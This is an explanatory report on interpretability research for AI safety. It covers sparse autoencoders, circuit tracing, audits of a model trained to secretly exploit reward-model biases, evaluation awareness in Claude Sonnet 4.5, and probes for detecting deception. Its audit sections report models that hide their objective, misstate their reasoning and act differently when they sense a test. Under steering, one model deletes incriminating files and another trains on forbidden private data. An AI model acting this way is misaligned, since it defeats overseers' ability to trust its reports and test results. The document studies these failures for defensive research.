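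In June 2024, OpenAI published work comparable to Anthropic's large-scale study. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The usual sparsity penalty makes autoencoders underestimate how strongly features activate, so they replaced it with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Only about 7% of the features were dead, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's work.

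Gao and colleagues also tested reconstruction more practically, by putting the reconstructed activations back into GPT-4 and measuring how well it still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A safety argument that relied on these features would therefore apply to a noticeably weaker model than the one people use, and the missing abilities could be the dangerous ones.

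Both companies were cautious about what their results meant for safety. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent lies without telling them. Any model trained on crime novels should have such a feature. They also found that Claude could list all the boroughs of London, while their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts rarer in the training data were more likely to be missing. OpenAI acknowledged that many of its features had no clear pattern, that it had no good way to check interpretations, and that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

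If an auditor searches 34 million features for information about a particular nerve agent and finds none, that is weak evidence that the model lacks that information. Claude could name London boroughs that had no feature, and the autoencoder tends to leave out rare, specialised information.

### Features that fail to fire

An autoencoder can also contain a feature that has a sensible label but fails to activate on some of the cases the label describes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A Is for Absorption*. They studied which letter a word begins with, because the right answer is known for every word in a model's vocabulary. They could therefore count a feature's misses, which is rarely possible for a concept like deception. They used Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its open Gemma 2 models, and trained some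 autoencoders of their own on other models.

Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to represent "begins with S" and fired on most such words, but did not fire on a few, such as "short", for no apparent reason. The autoencoder had a separate feature for the word "short", and the direction of that feature carried the first-letter information instead. They call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty is enough to cause it. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The word "snake" then has the activations (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). An accurate description of "short" uses both features at a value of 1, for a total of 2. But the autoencoder could tilt its second direction to (0.71, 0.71) and describe "short" with that feature alone, at a value of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is about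 30% lower, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the tilted version. The "begins with S" feature then no longer fires on "short".

This can happen whenever a specific concept always occurs with a general one, just as the word "short" always starts with "s". Many concepts in safety form such pairs. A general feature for fraud could fail to activate on invoice fraud if the autoencoder had a separate feature for it, and a monitor that used only the general feature would then miss every case of invoice fraud. Ordinary labelling would not reveal the gap, because invoice fraud would not be among the inputs that activate the general feature.

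Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder was not enough to solve the problem. They studied features for the first letters of words, and the rate of absorption for harmful concepts could be higher or lower. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) looked beyond spelling, using language models to write new texts that resembled the ones a feature responds to. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to respond to the new texts, and average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger. Adding more features may therefore not fix the problem of missing concepts.

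### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

Features describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. To learn how the model gets from one point to the next, researchers also look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. In a standard task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

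Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is faithful by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They can't just delete a component, because later layers need its output as input, so they have to choose a replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that choices like this can change the faithfulness score a great deal.

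In a hypothetical model, two components determine the score for "Mary". Component A contributes 3 and component B contributes 1, for a total of 4. A researcher claims that A alone is the circuit and tests this by replacing B's contribution.

| What replaces B's contribution | Value | Score with only A intact | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| B's average over similar sentences | 1 | 4 | 100% |
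| B's value from a sentence where "John" is correct | −1 | 2 | 50% |
| B's average over a different collection of text | 2 | 5 | 125% |

Every row uses the same circuit. Each choice is legitimate but tests something slightly different. Replacing B with its average over similar sentences keeps whatever B does on all of them, so it tests only whether A accounts for what varies between sentences. Replacing B with zero also removes this constant contribution.

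Miller and colleagues examined other researchers' published circuits and found that their faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to details of the test, such as whether it disabled whole components or only the connections between them. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Circuits can still be useful, and a researcher who states the method precisely can still make a meaningful claim. But if a developer reported in a safety case that an explanation was "90% faithful", regulators couldn't interpret the number, and the developer could have raised it by choosing an easier test.

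### Open problems, and later repairs

Two days before the full report came out, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review by about 30 researchers. They included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Stephen Casper, a member of the report's writing group. In much of the review, they describe what their field's own methods could not yet do.

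Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do and checking the descriptions. They found problems at every stage. Sparse autoencoders leave too much of the activations unexplained and take a lot of compute to train for large models. They rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, which may not always be true, and they don't capture how the directions are arranged, although that arrangement may carry information. They also split up activations rather than the computations that produce them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers have too often treated a plausible description as a conclusion rather than a hypothesis. They recommend testing descriptions on networks whose workings are known in advance, and on practical tasks that other methods can also attempt.

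Researchers have since reduced absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several autoencoders nested inside one another, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without help from the larger ones. In the spelling example, the smallest might contain only "begins with S". If this feature did not fire on "short", the squared error would be 2, but firing at a value of 1 reduces it to 1, so training now pushes the feature to fire. Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. Another design, OrtSAE, discourages features from pointing in similar directions and also reduces absorption, but neither design removes it completely.

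*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) partly solves the problem of incomparable scores with a benchmark that runs competing methods on the same tasks and models under the same rules. This doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. In its tests of how well methods locate the variables a model uses in a computation, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's plain neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the earlier dispute about illusions, did best.

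Anthropic went furthest in addressing the complaint about computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network of sparse features that feed into one another across layers, and traced which features led to a given output. This comes much closer to explaining individual outputs than any method available at the time of the January report. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they were explaining a replacement that only approximates the model.

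The more basic doubt is whether the features are the model's own units, and later work has mostly strengthened this doubt. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger autoencoders capture information that smaller ones miss, and that many features can be split further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, breaks down into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". An auditor who wanted a complete list of a model's concepts would therefore get a different list from each autoencoder.

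Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) then applied a version of the random-weights test from the saliency map research. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. Text has structure, and some of it survives a random network, much as the outline of the bird survived in the saliency maps. This result counts against the automated measures more than against the features, because features from a trained model may still contain things that these measures don't detect. But a high interpretability score is not evidence that the features show what a model learned.

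*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. These partly randomized autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. In a separate test on artificial data, where the true features were known, trained autoencoders recovered only a small share of them despite reconstructing the data fairly well. Good reconstruction was the main evidence the 2024 papers could offer that their features were complete, and these results suggest it is not enough.

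## Audits of 2025 that searched model internals for hidden problems

During 2025, Anthropic began using sparse autoencoders and related tools in alignment audits, which are investigations of whether a model has undesirable goals or behaviours that ordinary tests may miss. Bengio and colleagues mention two such efforts in the 2026 edition. They describe the first, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, as a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviours. The second is Anthropic's use of model internals to study situational awareness and "intent", for which they cite the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's abilities and safety tests.

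The reference list marks both works as industry-affiliated, and in both, Anthropic's researchers examined models that Anthropic had trained. In the first audit, the researchers had planted the problem, so they could check whether the auditors found it. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved no planted problem, so its findings could not be checked against a known answer.

### A model trained to please its graders

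Marks and colleagues built their test around reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judges. Real reward models have flaws, such as a preference for flattery, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these flaws instead of being helpful. The researchers gave their model this goal in an exaggerated form:

1. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which the documents presented as the findings of a University of Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in recipes, for example, and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.
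2. They trained it to act on most of these biases in its answers, but held a few back.
3. They penalised it for mentioning the biases, so that it would keep its reasons to itself.

The biases that were never rewarded in training show whether the model had learned a goal or only a list of habits. One of these was adding a verse about the poem itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) later found that the model added such a verse about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem. It had apparently learned to do whatever it "believed" reward models would score highly.

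Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams of researchers who did not know the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

### What the auditors owed to interpretability

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. Their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders mattered, because the teams that could look inside the model could also read the documents that described the biases. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a soup recipe could search the training data for "chocolate" and find a document that explained it. A real model's training data might contain no such document.

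Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the autoencoder in the original interpretability audit was trained on the invented documents. Autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts, so this training made it more likely to have a feature for the hidden objective. An outside auditor could not do the same without the training data, which a developer auditing its own model would have.

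Some purely behavioural methods, which don't examine activations, also worked. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal its biases when writing as the assistant, so they had it write as someone else. In one method, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. In another, it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of the samples did. If samples are independent, ten from the second method have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.886¹⁰) of including at least one that reveals something. Both methods require more control over the model's input than a chat product normally allows.

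The game is therefore good evidence that auditors with deep access can find a planted objective, and that interpretability can be one way to do so. It does not establish the detection rate needed for a safety argument. All four teams examined the same model with the same objective, so three successes out of four do not amount to a detection rate of 75%. Because that model did have a planted objective, the game also can't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

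### A replication that was harder to audit

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication of the experiment that anyone can download, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same invented documents but a simpler form of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained the model harder to keep its secret, by having another AI model devise ways to make it confess and then training it to resist them.

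Before the extra training in concealment, automated questioning often got the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's answer. The two methods that had the model write as someone else also stopped working. The success of behavioural methods against the original model therefore depended on how thoroughly its makers had trained it to hide, which auditors of a real model would not know.

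Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's internals with an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, which had never processed the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation at the point where the assistant starts its answer and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these activated when the model acted on a bias, for instance by recommending a film or giving a number needless decimal places. It also activated on the invented documents.

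This result is more encouraging than the original in one way, because the autoencoder had no special preparation. But in the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor working from those texts might label it "technical vocabulary" and not investigate further. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance partly because they knew what they had planted. They ran no blind audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

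They released the model as a testbed, which should be useful because outsiders can now compare auditing methods on a model whose goal is hard to uncover by simple questioning. But it is a single model with one kind of goal, so tests on it can't establish how often audits find hidden problems either.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

An auditor can use a feature to detect that a concept is present, but not to learn what the model does with it. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method for following features from one step to the next. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

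Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. The researchers leave attention unchanged and train a network of sparse features to imitate the MLPs. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a "replacement model" made of parts that people can label.

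The replacement model imitates the original only roughly. For a small 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of prompts, counting only prompts that the original got right without being very confident. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore hold the attention patterns fixed and add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output on that prompt then matches the original exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and an exact match does not prove that the two models work the same way.

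The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. For a source feature with activation *a* and a connection of strength *w*, the contribution is simply

*A* = *a* × *w*

and a later feature's input is the sum of the contributions that reach it. Suppose the features for "Texas" have a combined activation of 4 and connect to a "say Austin" feature with strength 0.5. They contribute 2. If "say a capital" features contribute 3 and a correction contributes 0.5, the total is 5.5. The graph then predicts that switching off "Texas" would lower the total to 3.5. (These figures are invented.)

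A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then suppress or activate the graph's features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In one published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised that the two cities go together.

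According to the graph, it did both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The shortcut was a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step account in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the two-step account is right. This is the same kind of test as swapping France for Japan to turn "euro" into "yen".

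Some of the checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer while they intervene, which guarantees that certain changes in earlier features will agree with the graph. They consider effects on the model's final output the most important evidence, and these include the Sacramento result. They also had to set some features well outside their normal range. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit this route less naturally.

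In an example closer to auditing, a model misreported its own reasoning. The researchers asked Claude to compute the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out its steps as though it had calculated the cosine, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and written 0.8 because 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. A single output would not have revealed this, though anyone could have found it by varying the hint and comparing the answers.

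Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, though they say this figure is hard to pin down. They also acknowledge that even the successful explanations captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples from that quarter, but an auditor may need to explain an output from the other three-quarters. The method also explained only one output at a time, so its successes support only the most modest of the claims about verification.

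One large gap in the graphs was attention. They showed what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it, so the cosine example could not explain what led Claude to use the hint. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added a way to explain attention patterns through features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a different method that finds the signals behind attention in the original model, without a replacement model. That would remove the concern that the replacement imitates the original poorly, but the method would still be limited to one prompt at a time.

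Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software in May 2025 and, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), described the graphs it produces as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Outsiders can use the tools to check the method on models whose weights are public, but they can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Claude's weights are private.

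### The planted objective, seen from inside

Lindsey and colleagues also applied circuit tracing to the model with the hidden objective and found a feature that responded to the supposed Oxford study and its list of biases. When they formatted 100 short questions or statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active in all 100, whatever the topic. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The training appears to have attached the biases to the assistant role.

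This feature and several related ones also affected what the model wrote. In the poem example, suppressing them lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another test, which used a question about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

In the recipe example, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate", but mostly because of ordinary cooking features rather than the features for reward models. The researchers had trained the chocolate habit directly, and it had become partly independent of the goal that explained it. An auditor who found such a goal in a real model and removed its features might therefore leave some of the trained habits in place. In this case, suppressing the reward-model features was still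 enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

This account of how a hidden goal can produce behaviour is far more detailed than anything the auditing teams needed. But the researchers produced it after the game to explain an objective they already knew, and the replacement network had been trained on the documents that described that objective.

### Signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

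Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, this time without a planted goal to find. It says this was, to its knowledge, the first such audit of a leading model. The researchers began with an open-ended comparison between the finished model and a version from early in post-training, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer to measure which features had become more active.

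On tests of misbehaviour, several features connected with artificiality were among those that had grown most. Anthropic singled out four of them:

- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content
- machine-generated text
- discussions of AI safety and the online communities interested in it

The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, which suggested evaluation awareness. The model's answers also suggested it, because they described scenarios as looking like tests more and more often as training went on.

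The comparison produced a list of candidate features, and Anthropic's researchers used judgement to pick out these four as the ones that made sense. On one set of staged scenarios, only two of the four ranked in the top ten, alongside features for word fragments, colons in data files and polite requests. The researchers also wrote the labels for the four by hand. Their interpretation is plausible, particularly since the model's output expressed the same thing.

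A second comparison used only the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one with the formula

amplified score = new + *α*(new − old)

If the old model scores the word "test" at 1 and the new model scores it at 2, setting *α* to 1 gives 3. This amplification, which does not require interpreting any activations, made Claude Sonnet 4.5 call scenarios tests more often and earlier, including in a case where it normally did not mention testing. This suggests that the model can be inclined to treat a scenario as a test without saying so.

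### Suppressing the awareness

The finding mattered because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in 100 staged scenarios that gave it the chance, such as by letting it delete evidence against itself. By the formula for clean test runs, this would bound the failure rate at about 3% if the tests resembled real use. But more than 80% of the time, the model said it was being tested.

Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness to measure how much it affected the model's behaviour. It used ten autoencoder features and four directions taken from pairs of prompts. For one pair, it took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". If the activations were (3, 1) for the fictional prompt and (1, 1) for the real one, the direction would be (2, 0). Subtracting this direction from the activations during a test would push the model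 towards treating the scenario as real.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the staged scenarios, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often, but in many cases this had little or no effect on its actions. In one scenario that the model had handled properly without mentioning a test, suppressing a "testing" direction led it to delete the incriminating files. This hints that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it.

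The increases were modest. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the staged scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, and even the highest rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were lower. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement over earlier models. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same suppression, which fits the view that later training also improved the model's behaviour in other ways.

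Anthropic found similar effects in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. For instance, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train a system on private user data that it had been told not to use. The model mostly became more likely to go along with harmful instructions or leading situations, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### What the controls rule out

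Suppressing features strongly enough might make any model behave badly, whichever features are chosen, so Anthropic also suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the ten it had selected. Suppressing the random features reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions in the staged scenarios, so the effect of the selected features was not just a result of damaging the model.

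This control is a better comparison for the features than for the directions from paired prompts. Anthropic did not adjust those directions to the same length, so some of them may have disturbed the model more than the random features did. The model deleted the files when steered with one of these directions. In that example it also didn't reason aloud about the deletion, although it usually does when misbehaving, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have just made it reason less well.

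A direction that seems to represent "this is a test" might also carry some of the model's tendency to act ethically. Removing it would then make behaviour worse even if test recognition had no effect. The comparison with random features can't rule this out. Anthropic thinks it unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but says it cannot exclude it.

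The researchers also checked whether the four original features mattered when nobody was manipulating them. They collected 1,000 responses from the early version of the model. Among those that did not mention testing, stronger activation of the features was weakly correlated with better behaviour. The features may contribute to how the model behaves in tests, but most of the variation between responses has other causes.

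Together, the experiments detected a problem that nobody had planted and showed that it probably made the model's test results look better than they should. This is useful evidence against the premise in a safety case that test results carry over to deployment. The experiments don't provide a corrected failure rate, because the 8–9% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at strengths the researchers tuned by hand, on scenarios that were still artificial.

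The audit is much weaker evidence that the model has no other problems. Anthropic reports no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and bases this partly on finding no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed. It calls these experiments "far from airtight". The search would have missed a deception feature that was already strong in the early version, and an autoencoder may have no usable feature for a rare kind of deception. Anthropic also does not report running the same search on a version of the model with a planted deceptive goal, which would have shown roughly how often the search finds such goals.

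Anthropic repeated the suppression tests for a later system card, which also includes a follow-up that used features to investigate cases where the model deceived by omission. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations still appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effect on behaviour has so far been modest.

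## Monitors that read internal activations, and the November 2025 update

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and the audit depended on researchers' judgement about which features to follow up. A monitor has a narrower job. It computes a score from the activations while the model is in use and raises an alarm if the score is too high. It has to detect a known problem often enough to be worth running, but it doesn't have to explain the model. The two Key Updates of 2025 discuss model internals mostly as inputs to monitors.

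### One sentence in October and one line in November

In the October update, DSIT describes models that detect tests and change their behaviour. It then adds, in one sentence, that researchers are improving ways to examine a system's internal components so they can better identify concerning behaviours. It cites two papers on using probes, one to detect deception and the other to detect evaluation awareness.

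In the November update, DSIT lists five places where a company can monitor an AI system: the hardware, the inputs, the internal computations, the chain of thought and the outputs. One line covers internal computations, describing them as a possible source of early signs of unsafe behaviour. The update gives no detection rates. Its passage on safety cases doesn't mention internal computations, and neither do the highlights of either update.

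The list appears in a discussion of "defence-in-depth", which means layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Being useful as one layer is a much easier standard to meet than verifying safety. A probe that missed one harmful request in five would be poor evidence that a model is safe. But if it were added to a text filter that also missed one in five, and the two failed independently, together they would miss only one in 25.

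### From labelled activations to an alarm

Researchers build a linear probe for deception in four steps:

1. They collect responses from the model and label each one as honest or deceptive.
2. They record the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network. This gives one vector per token, and the simplest probes average these into a single vector **x**.
3. A training algorithm finds a direction **w** and a constant *b* that separate the two groups as well as possible.
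4. They choose a threshold, using examples that played no part in the training. Any response that scores above it raises an alarm.

The probe's score is a dot product plus the constant, which a standard formula converts into a number between 0 and 1:

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training penalises the probe by −ln *p* for each deceptive example and by −ln(1 − *p*) for each honest one. Suppose **w** is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. A deceptive response with activations (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so *p* is 0.88 and the penalty is about 0.13. If *p* had been 0.1, the penalty would have been 2.3. An honest response with activations (1, 2) scores −1, so *p* is 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 classifies both responses correctly. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the probe miss more deceptive responses, as it would here with a threshold of 0.9.

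A method this simple can work only if the model represents the property in a simple way. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes it as the idea that models may store many concepts in linear subspaces.

The probe also adds very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. If the activations have 5,000 dimensions, a linear probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 10 billion weights already performs roughly 10 billion.

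### Steering, and edits that do not last

Steering is the matching intervention. Instead of measuring how far the activations point in a direction, researchers add or subtract that direction and let the rest of the model continue. Anthropic did this when it suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To remove a direction **d** of length 1 completely, they compute

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **d**)**d**

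The dot product of the activations (5, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is 0.

A direction that is good for detection can be bad for steering. Suppose neuron 1 holds a deception signal plus noise *n*, and neuron 2 holds only the same noise. An honest response gives (*n*, *n*) and a deceptive one gives (1 + *n*, *n*). The best probe uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1. This cancels the noise and gives 0 for an honest response and 1 for a deceptive one. If a developer steers a deceptive response by subtracting half of this direction, the activations become (0.5 + *n*, 0.5 + *n*). The probe then outputs 0, but half of the deception signal is still in neuron 1. Subtracting the difference between the two groups' averages, (1, 0), would have removed the whole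 signal without changing neuron 2.

There is some evidence that real models behave like this. In an online discussion with Marks, first author of the audit of the model with a hidden objective, another researcher described experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but mostly fitted spurious correlations, and their directions did not work for steering. The difference between averages worked for both. The comment was informal, although part of the result had appeared in a published paper. Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoder features steer. An earlier comparison found that simple baselines steer better, while *Steering LLMs?* argues that the features can outperform them.

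The November update describes a related kind of edit in its passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers have tried to remove concepts such as violence or abuse from a model's internal representations. According to DSIT, people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse these edits. Fine-tuning, which is further training, can restore the behaviour without rebuilding the pattern that the edit removed. DSIT also says that filtering harmful topics out of the training data may be harder to undo.

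Evidence from a model's internals therefore applies only to the weights someone examined. A developer might show that an edit made a released model safer, but a government would learn little from this about the modified copies people run a month later.

### Probes for deception

The Key Updates and the February 2026 edition all cite one study of internal monitoring, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained one of their probes on contrasting honest and dishonest responses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes this probe as a logistic regression, the kind of classifier explained above. It predicts whether a response was honest or deceptive, using activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds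 to.

Training data for such a probe is hard to label because deception is different from falsehood. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong says something false without deceiving anyone. A model can also mislead a user with carefully chosen true statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have effectively trained a lie detector.

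If a user asks a model to play someone who believes that the Earth is flat, the model will state falsehoods, but only because the user asked for them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* ran eight earlier probes, including one from Apollo, on responses in which the model plays characters who contradict the facts. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data, and the largest training set contained 129,776 responses. The paper reports probes that rely on spurious correlations, and failures on role-play. In a companion app where users constantly ask for fiction, a probe that fails on role-play could raise so many false alarms that nobody would read them.

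A second problem is that deception takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on short true and false statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, then tested the probes on ten richer sets of deceptive responses, drawn partly from Apollo's work. The kind of fact in the training statements explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance. The paper takes this as a sign that probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. It still recommends probes aimed at specific kinds of deception instead of a single general one.

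In one comparison, they ran every probe on a test set and reported the best result. This shows what a well-chosen probe could achieve, but a company monitoring a live system can't choose a probe that way because it doesn't know in advance which kind of deception it will encounter.

More varied training data solves at least part of the problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on responses rewritten in eight styles. Probes with standard training were fragile and seemed to get worse as models got larger. After varied styles were added to the training data, the probes recovered on styles they had not been trained on. This held for models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, and the apparent effect of size disappeared. Kumar therefore attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather than a basic limit of probes.

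He reports an average AUROC of about 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. It does not mean that a probe catches 98% of deceptive responses. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only about 72% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The real curves may have other shapes, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

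Kumar's result is encouraging for changes of style, where the same deception is worded differently. Developers can generate more wordings fairly easily, but they will find it much harder to collect examples of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of, which is the kind a safety argument most needs to rule out.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with sparse autoencoders

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception because people can usually judge them from the text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harmful requests to test whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training set, whereas a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features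 should have less opportunity to do so.

They worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a standard safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. A further 3,850 prompts from other sources tested how well the classifiers generalised. Some were harmful requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in it. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

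The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders lacked features specific to conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This helped, but the probe still did better. Classifiers that combined five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

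The autoencoders did reveal that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study that shares two authors with Google DeepMind's, reports that simple methods can find such faults in the data about as well. It also found that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

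Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they concluded that linear probes were good enough for monitoring that uses little compute. Their other reasons included feature absorption and failed attempts at other tasks.

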